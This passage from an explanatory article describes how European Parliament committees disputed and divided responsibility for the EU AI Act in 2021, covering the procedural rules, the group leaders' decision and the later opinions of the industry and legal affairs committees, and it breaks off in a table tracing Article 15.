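# The European Parliament's 2021 dispute over which committees would handle the EU AI Act, and the role of the industry committee (ITRE)

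## How the European Parliament assigned a bill to its committees in 2021

After the European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 April 2021, four committees of the European Parliament disagreed for seven months over which would lead work on it. On 1 December the leaders of Parliament's political groups split the lead between the committee for the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and the one for civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE), as Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported the next day. The Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) and the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) became associated committees, a lesser status that still gave each sole charge of some articles.

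The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Like most EU laws, it began as a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. It could become law only once Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, had agreed on the same text. Parliament does its detailed work on such proposals in twenty standing committees. Usually one committee takes charge of a bill and the others may comment on it. Parliament's rules call the one in charge the "committee responsible", but it is more commonly known as the lead committee.

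### What a lead committee controls

The lead committee appoints the rapporteur, the member who drafts its report. For a bill, the report is mainly a list of amendments to the Commission's text. The committee debates the draft, votes on it and sends the result to the plenary, the full assembly of members. The lead committee also sets the deadline for other committees' comments.

The lead committee's control over the talks with the Council mattered at least as much. Under the rules at the time, a majority of the committee's members could decide to open negotiations on the basis of their report. The President then announced that decision in plenary, and the talks could begin unless a tenth of Parliament's members asked for a vote by the end of the following day. A committee's report could therefore become Parliament's negotiating position without a plenary vote on any amendment.

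The talks take place in trilogues, which are closed meetings between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, and the chair of the lead committee presides over it. Each political group may add a shadow rapporteur, the member who follows the bill on the group's behalf. The team reports back to the lead committee, which votes first on any provisional agreement and must accept or reject it as a whole. The plenary then votes on the agreement as a single package, unless it decides otherwise.

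Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that Parliament and Council concluded 89% of legislative proposals at first reading in the 2014–2019 term and 86% in the 2019–2024 term. It attributed the high share to trilogues. A committee that took no part in those negotiations therefore had little chance to fix the text afterwards.

### Opinions, associated committees and joint committees

In 2021, three rules governed what role a committee could have in a bill if it was not the sole lead. Rule 56 covered ordinary opinions, Rule 57 covered exclusive and shared competences, and Rule 58 covered the joint committee procedure. Their wording is in the May 2023 edition of the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023). The numbers of Rules 57 and 58 there match those in IMCO's minutes from October 2021, during the dispute (European Parliament, 2021). The numbering has since changed,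 and in the July 2025 rules (European Parliament, 2025) Rule 57 covers ordinary opinions.

Under Rule 56, a committee with an interest in a bill assigned to another committee could ask the President to name it as an opinion-giving committee. It appointed its own rapporteur and voted on its own amendments, which had to stay within its remit. The lead committee had to put those amendments to a vote but could reject all of them. Rule 56 barred the opinion-giving committee from tabling amendments in plenary, though its members could still try to persuade their political groups to do so. Its chair and rapporteur could attend the lead committee's meetings on the bill as advisers, but they had no seat in the talks with the Council.

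Under Rule 57, the Conference of Presidents (Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups) could make a committee an associated committee if a bill fell "almost equally" within the remits of two or more committees, or if different parts of it belonged to different committees. As under Rule 56, the lead committee drafted and voted on the report, and the associated committee drafted and voted on an opinion. But the committees had to agree on a timetable, and their rapporteurs had to keep each other informed and try to agree on their texts. The chairs and rapporteurs also had to identify which parts of the bill fell within the associated committee's exclusive competence and which parts the two committees shared.

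An invented example shows why that marking mattered. Suppose IMCO leads on a bill about household robots, with ITRE as associated committee, and Article 30 requires every member state to run a test laboratory for small firms. ITRE votes to make the laboratory free, but most IMCO members would prefer to charge the firms.

If Article 30 is within ITRE's exclusive competence, IMCO must include ITRE's amendment in its report without a vote. If IMCO leaves it out anyway, ITRE may table it directly in plenary. If the two committees share the article, IMCO votes on the amendment and may reject it, but ITRE may then take it to the plenary. Under an ordinary Rule 56 opinion, IMCO's rejection would have been final.

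Shared competence in effect gave an associated committee a right of appeal to the plenary, while exclusive competence put its text into the report from the start. The appeal was useful only if the plenary voted on amendments, and a lead committee could enter trilogues on the basis of its report alone. In that case, Parliament's opening position would include the free laboratory if ITRE had exclusive competence, but not if the competence was shared. Even with exclusive competence, the plenary could still vote down ITRE's wording, and Parliament's negotiators could trade it away to the Council.

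Rule 57 guaranteed the associated committee little in the talks themselves. Its rapporteur had a place in Parliament's delegation to the Conciliation Committee, which meets when Parliament and Council have failed to agree after two readings. Most bills never get past the first reading, so the Conciliation Committee would probably not meet. Neither Rule 57 nor the rule on negotiations guaranteed the associated rapporteur a seat in the trilogues. If the committees disagreed about how to run the talks, the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs, which includes all committee chairs, settled the arrangements.

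That gap probably explains the informal labels "56+" and "57+", which committees used for an opinion or an association with something extra. Neither label appears in Rule 56 or Rule 57, so the chairs had to agree on what the extra would be for each bill. The obvious request was access to the shadow rapporteurs' meetings or to the trilogues.

Under Rule 58, the joint committee procedure, two or more committees led on a bill together. The Conference of Presidents could order this if the subject was of major importance and fell "indissociably" within the remits of several committees. Each committee appointed a rapporteur, and the rapporteurs wrote a single draft report. The committees examined it in joint meetings, with their chairs presiding together, and adopted it in a joint vote. No committee had to accept another's amendments, since all amendments went to that same vote. A committee whose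 members lost the vote had no separate route to the plenary, because the committees could use the rights of a lead committee "only when they are acting jointly". They also had to act jointly in talks with the Council, so Parliament's negotiating team included the rapporteurs and chairs of all the joint committees. If a bill went to conciliation, they were members of Parliament's delegation by right.

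A committee was not necessarily better off under Rule 58 than under Rule 57. Under Rule 58, a joint lead committee had influence over every article but did not have the final say on any of them. Under Rule 57, the lead committee could not outvote an associated committee on the few articles where the associated committee had exclusive competence, but the associated committee's place in the talks that would decide what became of those articles was uncertain.

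### How Parliament settled a dispute over competence

The President of Parliament referred each new proposal to a committee and announced the referral in plenary. In doubtful cases, the President could put the question to the Conference of Presidents before the announcement. Otherwise, it was up to the committees to object, using the procedure in Rule 211 of Parliament's rules.

A dispute had to reach the Conference of Committee Chairs within four weeks of the announcement, which could come well after the Commission's proposal. For the AI Act, the gap was almost seven weeks. The committee chairs could also settle the dispute among themselves, although they needed authorisation if their agreement involved associated committees. If they did not agree, the Conference of Committee Chairs made a recommendation, or its chair did so alone if the members could not produce one. The political group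 leaders in the Conference of Presidents then made the final decision and were free to depart from the recommendation.

The group leaders in the Conference of Presidents had six weeks to decide. In the 2021 wording, this period ran from "the submission of the question", meaning when the dispute went to the committee chairs, so any time the chairs spent looking for a compromise left the group leaders with less. If the six weeks passed without a decision, the recommendation took effect as though the Conference of Presidents had approved it. On paper, then, no dispute could last more than ten weeks from the announcement in plenary.

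This design was flawed because the recommendation had no deadline of its own. If the six weeks ran out before anyone had made a recommendation, there was nothing to take effect, and the rule had no provision for what should happen next. The European Parliament's *Draft Report on amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure* (2023), written by the German member Gabriele Bischoff, proposed a time limit for the recommendation "with a view to avoiding delays". It also proposed starting the six weeks on the day the recommendation reached the Conference of Presidents. It described this change as a clarification, which suggests that people in Parliament had read the old text differently, although its wording was clear.

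Most questions of this kind caused no controversy. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2021) for 7 October 2021 contain a short list of newly associated committees, without reasons. One entry concerns a LIBE report on the rule of law, for which five other committees were to give opinions, two of them as associated committees under Rule 57. Rule 210 in principle limited a referral to three committees at a time but allowed exceptions, and six committees could evidently work on one file.

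### The bill and the four remits

The Commission's proposal, COM(2021) 206, was a regulation of 85 articles that sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places. It allowed "high-risk" systems under certain conditions. These systems were AI components in products that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, such as machinery and medical devices, and systems used in listed fields including recruitment, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider would have to show that it had managed risks, controlled the quality of its data, kept records, made human oversight possible and reached a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Lighter duties applied to some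 other systems. Chatbot providers, for example, would have to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. The proposal also provided for "regulatory sandboxes", where firms could test new systems under a regulator's supervision, as well as help for small providers, a European board of national regulators, voluntary codes of conduct and fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission based the proposal on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market and, for the limits on biometric identification by police, on its power to protect personal data.

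Annex VI of Parliament's rules listed the subjects each committee handled. Parliament had adopted the annex in January 2014, and it did not mention artificial intelligence, so each committee had to base its claim to the bill on broader headings.

IMCO's remit included the free movement of goods, the harmonisation of technical standards, the digital single market, the enforcement of single market rules and the economic interests of consumers. This closely matched the legal structure of the bill, whose conditions for high-risk systems, checks before sale and supervision afterwards all followed EU product safety law. IMCO had the best claim by number of articles, and the President first referred the bill to it.

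LIBE could base its claim on fundamental rights, personal data protection, most forms of discrimination, police and judicial cooperation, and border and migration control. Relatively few articles dealt directly with these subjects, but those that did covered the bans and some of the most sensitive high-risk uses. The Commission's choice of data protection as a second legal basis also helped LIBE's case.

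The heading most favourable to JURI was "ethical questions related to new technologies". The annex said JURI was to handle these questions by "applying the associated committee procedure with the relevant committees", and it specified no procedure for the other three committees' subjects. Read literally, this made JURI the lead committee and the others associated committees. JURI's claim under this heading therefore depended on whether the AI Act was a law about the ethics of a technology. The bill's rules on human oversight, transparency and codes of conduct could support that reading, as could the public debate that had preceded it, but the Commission had drafted the bill as market regulation. JURI was also responsible for civil and commercial law and for intellectual property, but the proposal changed little in either area.

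ITRE was responsible for industrial policy and "the application of new technologies", including measures for small and medium-sized firms. It also covered research and innovation, information technology and its security, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. "The application of new technologies" is probably the phrase in the annex that comes closest to describing artificial intelligence. ITRE's difficulty was that the bill mainly regulated the sale and use of AI and did little to promote it. The only articles that clearly belonged to ITRE were those on sandboxes, help for small providers, and requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

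The rules allowed more than one way to assign the bill. Sandboxes and cybersecurity were separable parts, as described in Rule 57. Market rules and fundamental rights were much harder to separate because a single article could concern both. The article that classed police software as high-risk determined both what a company had to do before selling it and what protection a suspect would have against it. There is a fair case that such matters were "indissociably" shared, the condition for a joint lead under Rule 58, at least between IMCO and LIBE.

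## The dispute from April to December 2021

IMCO had already started to treat the AI Act as its own when the President of Parliament referred it to the committee in plenary on 8 June 2021. On 27 May, IMCO's coordinators, who represent the political groups in the committee's procedural business, gave the report to the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) for two points. Each group gets points according to its size and uses them to claim the reports it wants. An English annex to IMCO's Finnish minutes, the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja Kokous 26. toukokuuta 2021* (2021), records the decision and, in the same entry, lists four committees for opinions: ITRE, LIBE, JURI and the environment committee (ENVI).

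Three of those four wanted a larger role than giving an opinion. LIBE asked to share the lead under Rule 58, while JURI and ITRE each challenged IMCO's lead. The Committee on Culture and Education (CULT), which was not on the May list, asked to become an associated committee under Rule 57. Under the four-week rule, the dispute had to reach the Conference of Committee Chairs by 6 July.

Anna Cavazzini, the German Green who chaired IMCO, answered all four claims in a letter to the chair of that body, Antonio Tajani of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). She asked to keep the lead and offered the others cooperation under Rules 56 and 57, according to IMCO's minutes for 11 October (European Parliament, *Protokols Sanāksme 2021. gada 11. oktobrī*, 2021).

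Her offer resembled a settlement IMCO had won that spring. On 29 April, eight days after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the group leaders confirmed IMCO as sole lead on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. LIBE, JURI and ITRE became associated committees and shared competence with IMCO over the whole text. The same three committees were asking for more on the AI Act.

Tajani and the chairs of the committees concerned met online on 29 September but found no solution. The Conference of Committee Chairs issued its recommendation on 8 October.

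### The committees' arguments

IMCO's minutes list what each committee wanted but give no reasons, even for IMCO's own claim. Table.Media reported in general terms on 14 October that several committees were criticising IMCO's sole leadership. The committees' earlier work on AI gives some idea of what they could have argued.

JURI had done the most earlier work on AI. In autumn 2020 it approved reports on the ethics of AI, civil liability and intellectual property, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. Two were "legislative" reports, the kind Parliament uses to ask the Commission for a new law. The Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco wrote one of them. Parliament adopted resolutions on all three subjects that October, and the Commission mentioned them in the introduction to the AI Act, as the German version printed by the Bundestag shows. JURI could therefore have argued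 that the bill was partly a response to its own work, which would also have supported its claim to the ethics of technology. There is no evidence, however, that JURI relied on the 2020 reports in its challenge.

LIBE's own report, on AI in criminal law, was before the full Parliament in the week of the recommendation. On 4 October EDRi (2021), a network of digital rights groups, joined 41 human rights organisations in urging members to support LIBE's text and reject amendments that, in their view, would allow discriminatory predictive policing and mass biometric surveillance. The AI Act's most disputed articles dealt with similar questions, so LIBE had a clear interest in the bill. But again, there is no evidence that LIBE cited the report when it asked for a joint lead.

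ITRE's case is the hardest to reconstruct because its published decisions from the period contain no argument from its chair, the Romanian EPP member Cristian-Silviu Bușoi, or from anyone else. The coordinators' decisions of 14 July, annexed to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 2 septembre 2021* (2021), cover corporate sustainability reporting, product safety and a delegation to Washington, but not the AI Act. The deadline for raising a dispute had passed a week earlier, which makes the omission less surprising.

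On 11 November, ITRE's coordinators assigned the committee's opinion on the AI Act to the EPP for five points, according to an annex to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 30 novembre 2021* (2021). The number of points is hard to interpret because committees do not necessarily use the same scale. But ITRE was preparing to give an opinion five months after challenging IMCO's lead and three weeks before the final decision, so it had probably accepted that it would not lead.

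CULT's reasons are also undocumented. But it asked only for association, which was a modest request for a committee responsible for education, because the bill classed some AI systems used in schools and universities as high-risk.

### Disputes over other bills

The same committees were also arguing over other bills, sometimes with their positions reversed. ITRE led on the Data Governance Act, a law on sharing data, and refused IMCO's request to be associated. IMCO then asked for "Rule 56+", but ITRE refused that too, offering an ordinary opinion and invitations to meetings until ITRE had adopted its report. ITRE's rapporteur later let IMCO's rapporteur into the trilogues because she had found IMCO's contribution useful.

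ITRE also led on the bill for a European digital identity and offered IMCO two provisions on accessibility. On 4 October, four days before the AI Act recommendation, ITRE, JURI and LIBE sent the committee chairs an agreement that gave JURI some of the provisions IMCO had asked for. IMCO protested and obtained better terms on 27 October, including shared competence over digital wallets. Meanwhile, on a bill about foreign subsidies, IMCO was itself asking the International Trade committee (INTA) for a joint lead.

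IMCO and ITRE acted alike in these disputes, each defending sole control where it had it and asking for a share where it did not. The overlapping disputes may help explain why the meeting of 29 September failed, because any concession on the AI Act could have become a precedent in the next dispute. The chairs could equally have traded one bill against another, but the minutes do not record such a trade.

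### The recommendation and the decision

The group leaders decided on the evening of 1 December, Table.Media reported. The minutes of IMCO's meeting on 25 January 2022, *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 25 januari 2022* (European Parliament, 2022), record both the recommendation and the final decision.

| Committee | Request | Recommendation, 8 October | Decision, 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO | Sole lead | Joint lead with JURI | Joint lead with LIBE |
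| JURI | Challenged IMCO's lead | Joint lead with IMCO | "Rule 57+": associated, exclusive and shared competences |
| LIBE | Joint lead | Associated, shared competences | Joint lead with IMCO |
| ITRE | Challenged IMCO's lead | Associated, exclusive and shared competences | Same as recommended |
| CULT | Association | Associated, shared competences | Same as recommended |

The leaders in effect swapped the positions of JURI and LIBE, but their decision gave JURI more than the recommendation had offered LIBE. LIBE would have had only shared competences, while JURI received the "plus" and exclusive competence over some articles, including those on human oversight and transparency.

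The leaders had used "Rule 57+" six weeks earlier, on 20 October, when they gave INTA the lead on foreign subsidies and made IMCO and the economic affairs committee (ECON) associated committees, according to IMCO's November minutes (European Parliament, *Protokol Mødet den 8. november 2021*, 2021). IMCO had wanted a joint lead on that bill but received exclusive competence over parts of one article and a share of several chapters. In both cases the label went to a committee that had failed to get the lead or joint lead it wanted, so the label may have served partly as compensation.

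ITRE's position did not change between October and December. Giving it sole charge of the articles on cybersecurity and on help for small firms took relatively little away from the lead committees, whichever committees those were.

### Why the leaders departed from the recommendation

No one involved appears to have explained the change publicly, and IMCO's minutes record the outcome without a reason, so any explanation is inference. Table.Media wrote on 14 October that the recommendation seemed to be rekindling the conflict.

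The most convincing explanation is that the recommendation was hard to defend on the merits. It gave LIBE a weaker position than ITRE, even on the limits to police use of facial recognition, and IMCO and LIBE were a more natural pair for this bill than IMCO and JURI. This does not explain why the leaders took seven and a half weeks to act.

 explanation, although it does not account for the seven and a half weeks the leaders needed to act on it.

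Bargaining between the political groups is another possibility. The leaders were bargaining over other bills that autumn. Agence Europe's *‘Fit for 55’ legislative package, distribution of files between European Parliament committees* reported that on 7 October they put off dividing the "Fit for 55" climate package among committees after S&D tabled a rival plan. They postponed the decision again a week later. One source in Agence Europe's *‘Fit for 55’, European Parliament Conference of Presidents postpones decision* (2021) blamed a lack of time, while another said that the EPP and the liberal group Renew Europe opposed the S&D plan. Neither report mentions the AI Act.

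The posts the groups eventually held are consistent with a deal. Minutes of a joint hearing in March 2022, published by the European Parliament (2022), list Brando Benifei of S&D as rapporteur for IMCO and Dragoș Tudorache of Renew for LIBE. The EPP's Axel Voss was rapporteur for JURI, and Eva Maydell, also of the EPP, was rapporteur for ITRE. CULT's rapporteur was the Green member Marcel Kolaja. If the leaders had followed the recommendation and JURI had still chosen Voss, the EPP would have led the bill alongside S&D. Instead, Renew led it with S&D, and the EPP, Parliament's largest group, held the posts in two associated committees with exclusive competences.

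This is weak evidence, because the same distribution could have arisen without a deal. Committees allocate their own posts, and S&D and the EPP had secured the IMCO and ITRE posts before 1 December. JURI might also have chosen someone else if it had been a joint lead. Tudorache was an obvious candidate anyway, because he chaired Parliament's special committee on AI. Even so, the groups had treated AI posts as negotiable before. In 2020, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*, S&D wanted that special committee to deal only with AI, while Renew wanted it to cover digital policy more widely.

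The group leaders had also rewritten an earlier recommendation. In March 2021 the committee chairs recommended that IMCO and ENVI jointly lead on a batteries regulation, but on 29 April the leaders gave the lead to ENVI alone and made IMCO an associated committee. According to the European Parliament's minutes for May, that change came from a proposal by the political groups. This sort of explanation is missing for the AI Act.

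The leaders accepted most recommendations more readily. On 25 November, six days before the AI Act decision, they endorsed two, on machinery products and on consumer credit. IMCO kept the sole lead on both bills, according to its minutes for 1 December (European Parliament, *Πρακτικά Συνεδρίαση της 1ης Δεκεμβρίου 2021*, 2021). The employment committee had asked for association on machinery, and ECON had tried to take over consumer credit, but each ended up with an ordinary opinion.

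IMCO's minutes for May, October, November and December 2021 mention nine disputes that reached a recommendation and a decision by the leaders. The leaders followed the seven recommendations that kept one committee in the lead and departed from the two that proposed a joint lead, on batteries and on the AI Act. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that a joint lead creates a second rapporteur, often from a different group, so the choice of the second committee matters more to the group leaders than an ordinary opinion does.

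### The six-week limit

The leaders decided 54 days after the recommendation, although the rules gave them six weeks (42 days). How serious this was depends on when the six weeks began.

If the leaders' deadline was counted from the recommendation, it fell on 19 November. IMCO's coordinators noted on 8 November that they expected a decision on the 18th, one day before that deadline. This may mean that Parliament was counting from the recommendation, but 18 November was also a Thursday, when the leaders often met. If the deadline was counted this way, the recommendation should have taken effect automatically when the leaders missed it, and JURI should have become joint lead.

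The 2021 wording suggests that the six-week period began earlier, when the dispute went to the committee chairs. That had to happen by 6 July, so the period ended no later than 17 August. No recommendation existed then that could take effect, so the leaders could still choose LIBE more than fifteen weeks after the deadline.

In practice, Parliament seems to have been flexible about these deadlines. The leaders changed the batteries recommendation after 51 days, also more than six weeks. In the foreign subsidies dispute, the committee chairs extended a deadline of 20 September. IMCO's minutes contain no record of an extension for the AI Act, or of JURI claiming that the recommendation had already taken effect.

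### The length of the delay

Parliament took 224 days from the Commission's proposal to decide who would lead. The President announced the referral 48 days after the proposal. The committees and their chairs then took 122 days to reach a recommendation, and the group leaders took the remaining 54. More than half of the delay came before the leaders had a recommendation to consider, although their change of mind attracted more attention.

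The decision on the AI Act was somewhat slow even by the standards of 2021. It came 176 days after referral, compared with 140 for consumer credit, where a committee had also challenged IMCO's lead. Both decisions took at least twice the ten weeks the rules formally allowed.

The machinery products regulation gives a better idea of how much the dispute delayed the AI Act. The Commission proposed both on the same day, and IMCO was in charge of the machinery bill from the start. The employment committee wanted only to be associated, so IMCO could work on the bill while the two committees argued. On 1 December, hours before the leaders settled the dispute over the AI Act, IMCO was already discussing amendments to its draft report on machinery, while work on the AI Act had not formally begun. The comparison somewhat overstates the delay, because the machinery bill was narrower and less controversial.

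Another 55 days passed before IMCO and LIBE held their first joint meeting on the bill, on 25 January 2022. The Christmas break and Parliament's mid-term change of committee posts probably account for some of this gap; IMCO re-elected Cavazzini as its chair that same morning. Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022) reported that members questioned Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, for two and a half hours. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, surveillance issue debated in European Parliament committee* described a generally warm reception for the proposal and a debate that included surveillance.

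The Council did not have to wait for Parliament, and its Slovenian presidency circulated a first partial compromise text on 29 November 2021, two days before the group leaders' decision. The member states agreed on their full position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. A European Parliament summary lists the Council's main changes, including new wording on law enforcement and substantially rewritten provisions on regulatory sandboxes.

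Parliament was ready to negotiate about six months after the Council. The dispute may not explain all of that delay, although it lasted about as long. IMCO and LIBE worked on the bill for more than sixteen months after their first joint meeting, and starting earlier would not necessarily have brought the vote forward by the same amount.

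## What ITRE and JURI did with their roles, 2022 to 2024

ITRE adopted its opinion on the AI Act in June 2022, and JURI adopted its own in September. Both committees proposed changes throughout the bill, but IMCO and LIBE apparently had to accept their wording on only six articles. On those six, Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 followed the two committees almost word for word. Negotiations with the Council then removed much of what ITRE and JURI had added.

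### The division of articles

The group leaders' decision of 1 December 2021 gave both committees exclusive and shared competences, but the European Parliament minutes do not name any articles. The most complete list of the articles is in *KI-VO* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The firm's later version, *Zuständige Parlamentsausschüsse*, uses the numbering of the final law.

| Committee | Article under exclusive competence | Commission's number | Final number |
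|---|---|---|---|
| ITRE | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | 15 |
| ITRE | Measures for small firms and start-ups | 55 | 62 |
| JURI | Information for users | 13 | 13 |
| JURI | Human oversight | 14 | 14 |
| JURI | Transparency rules for certain AI systems | 52 | 50 |
| JURI | Codes of conduct | 69 | 95 |

This list is probably right, although neither committee's opinion marks the articles it controlled. Soon after the decision, *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from the German internet industry association eco, described JURI's share the same way, as individual articles on transparency, human control and codes of conduct. Parliament's position also fits the list, because each of the six articles follows the opinion of the committee named in the table.

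Taylor Wessing named only one of the shared articles, Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk and on which CULT had a say. ITRE would have had a good claim to share Article 53, on regulatory sandboxes, but it is unclear whether it did.

Some press coverage understated ITRE's role. In March 2022 Table.Media counted seven committees working on the bill and placed ITRE among those that could only give an opinion, alongside the environment and transport committees. It said only JURI had exclusive competences. IMCO's minutes contradict this, and the cover of ITRE's opinion lists ITRE as an associated committee under Rule 57.

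Most of the two committees' amendments were only advisory. ITRE adopted 83 amendments, of which 15 concerned Articles 15 and 55. JURI adopted 154, of which 32 concerned its four articles. These counts leave out the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law.

### ITRE's opinion

Table.Media reported on 17 December 2021 that ITRE had chosen Eva Maydell to draft its opinion, but the procedure page of the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) dates her appointment to 11 January 2022. Her draft is dated 3 March, and the committee discussed it on 21 March. The adopted opinion is dated 14 June and records a vote of 61 to 2. Both votes against came from The Left, and members of every other political group voted in favour.

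ITRE mainly wanted Article 55 to help more firms. The Commission had proposed support for "small-scale providers", a term that covered micro and small enterprises. ITRE replaced it with "SMEs", which added medium-sized firms, and reserved priority access to sandboxes for SMEs and start-ups established in the EU. It also asked member states to help small firms take part in writing technical standards. Under its text, the Commission would have to regularly assess these firms' certification and compliance costs.

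ITRE's best-known proposal, a new definition of AI, was outside its exclusive articles. The Commission had defined an AI system as software developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex, which ranged from machine learning to statistical and search methods. ITRE removed the reference to the annex and defined AI as a "machine-based system" that works with varying levels of autonomy and produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This closely followed the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

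Maydell set out the reasons in the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022). The OECD had already negotiated its definition with other countries, and companies should not have to use one definition inside the EU and another outside it. A shared definition would also make it easier to agree on international standards. These are good reasons to use the same wording as other countries, but they do not determine how much software the law should cover. ITRE's definition could still be read broadly, since much ordinary software makes predictions or recommendations. ITRE also kept the annex and the Commission's power to update it, even though its definition no longer mentioned the annex.

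The lead rapporteurs had a different priority. In May 2022 Tudorache argued that a narrow definition would allow some AI to escape oversight, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. Parliament nevertheless adopted a definition close to the OECD's in 2023. The final Act's definition is also close to the OECD's, but it follows the version revised in November 2023. ITRE, which had no power to impose a definition, therefore got the approach it wanted but not its exact wording.

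ITRE also proposed two exemptions for research, again only as advice. One covered research activities that did not lead to an AI system being sold or put into service. The other covered systems already in service if their sole purpose was scientific research "in the general interest of the Union". Under these proposals, a university could use an AI system in its own experiments without meeting the Act's requirements, but would lose the exemption if it started using the same system to select students.

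The Slovenian presidency's compromise text of November 2021 already had exemptions very similar to ITRE's, so ITRE may well have borrowed them. The final Act contains both kinds, but it is hard to credit ITRE with either, because the Council had proposed them first and JURI wrote its own version of the exemption for research activities.

ITRE wanted the Commission to run an EU-wide sandbox programme and help less experienced member states. It suggested in a recital that sandboxes should later become compulsory. The final Act went further and required every member state to have at least one, alone or with other countries.

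The committee also changed some of Maydell's ideas. Her draft called for a European benchmarking authority, perhaps a new institute, to work out how to measure whether an AI system was accurate enough. In the adopted amendments, the proposed European Artificial Intelligence Board would only bring national authorities together and issue non-binding guidance. The committee also dropped a recital on general-purpose AI, systems that can serve many purposes. Under Maydell's draft, legal responsibility would have fallen mainly on whoever gave such a system a specific use, with technical help from the original developer.

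### JURI's opinion

Axel Voss would have preferred JURI to lead on the bill, eco reported. JURI appointed him rapporteur for its opinion on 10 January 2022 and discussed the bill three times by the end of March. At the third discussion, he said the committee should focus first on definitions, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament*. JURI adopted the opinion on 5 September by 17 votes to 1, as the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) records.

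JURI used its exclusive articles mostly to give people more information. Its version of Article 13 would have required a company using a high-risk system to understand the system well enough to explain its decisions to the people affected. Under Article 52, users of emotion recognition systems would have had to get people's consent as well as inform them. Deepfake labels would have had to name the person or company behind the deepfake where possible. JURI also rewrote Article 69 so that voluntary codes of conduct would address matters such as vulnerable groups and the diversity of development teams.

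Many of JURI's most ambitious proposals concerned articles it did not control. It added six general principles for all AI systems, a duty to promote "AI literacy", and rights to complain to a regulator and to receive an explanation of decisions based on AI. It also proposed obligations for the original developers of general-purpose AI, including requirements on risk management and data quality when a system might be used for high-risk purposes. This went further than Maydell's draft.

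Some of these proposals were tied to articles that JURI did control. For example, its version of Article 14 required the people overseeing an AI system to have enough AI literacy "in accordance with Article 4b", a new article that JURI was proposing only as advice. If IMCO and LIBE had accepted Article 14 but rejected Article 4b, the law would have referred to an article that did not exist. JURI's versions of Articles 13 and 69 similarly referred to the right to an explanation and the general principles. These links gave the lead committees a practical reason to accept JURI's other proposals, though JURI may have intended them only to make the bill consistent.

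Parliament adopted the principles, the literacy duty and both rights, with changes. JURI had written that all operators "shall respect" the principles. Parliament's version only required operators to "make every effort" to follow them, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the amended text. The principles appear only in a recital of the final Act, while AI literacy became Article 4. The final Act also kept the rights to complain and to an explanation, but the right to an explanation covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems.

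Parliament did not adopt two of JURI's other proposals. JURI wanted to delete the exemption for AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes, and to exempt low-risk systems used strictly between businesses from the high-risk requirements.

### Drafting the compromises

Once the opinions and other amendments had been submitted, the lead rapporteurs and the groups' shadow rapporteurs had to combine thousands of proposals into compromise texts. Around the end of June 2022, IMCO and LIBE held a joint meeting and asked the shadow rapporteurs from other committees to state their priorities, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022). JURI had not yet adopted its opinion, so this consultation came earlier than the formal process required.

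JURI was supposed to have better access than ITRE because the group leaders had given it "Rule 57+". The minutes do not define the "plus" for the AI Act, but they show what the similar label "56+" meant in January 2022 for an ITRE-led report on industrial strategy. The chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs recommended inviting the rapporteurs of three other committees, including IMCO, to ITRE's hearings and shadow rapporteurs' meetings. They would also meet separately with ITRE's rapporteur about their particular concerns.

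JURI's "plus" on the AI Act may have meant something similar. But Taylor Wessing's table attributes an "extended role in negotiations" to ITRE and describes JURI's role as general support alongside its exclusive competences. The firm may have been describing association loosely, or the committees' working arrangements may have differed from the labels in the group leaders' decision.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2022), a set of draft compromises on confidentiality and penalties dated 21 October, gives an idea of how the lead committees treated advice they could reject. It sorts amendments into those the compromise would cover, those that would "fall" if it passed, and those left for later. JURI's proposal to add the word "remedies" to the heading of that part of the bill was due to fall. JURI had no exclusive competence there, so the drafters could leave the word out. The omission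 did JURI little harm, since Parliament later put the new remedies in another part of the bill.

### Article 15 from proposal to law

Article 15 is the best test of ITRE's influence, because ITRE controlled it and amended almost every paragraph. The article requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applications, to make sufficiently few mistakes, cope with unexpected inputs and resist tampering.

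| Subject | Commission, April 2021 | ITRE, June 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Adds safety, security by design and by default, and state-of-the-art measures | Same as ITRE | Close to the Commission's text |
| Measuring accuracy and robustness | No provision | Board brings national authorities together and issues non-binding guidance | Similar, but a new AI Office does this and includes international authorities | Commission encourages benchmarks and measurement methods |
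| EU cybersecurity agency (ENISA) | No provision | Involved alongside the Board | Same as ITRE | No provision |
| Statements about accuracy | Provider must include them in the instructions | Adds that they must be clear and not misleading | Same as ITRE | Commission's text |
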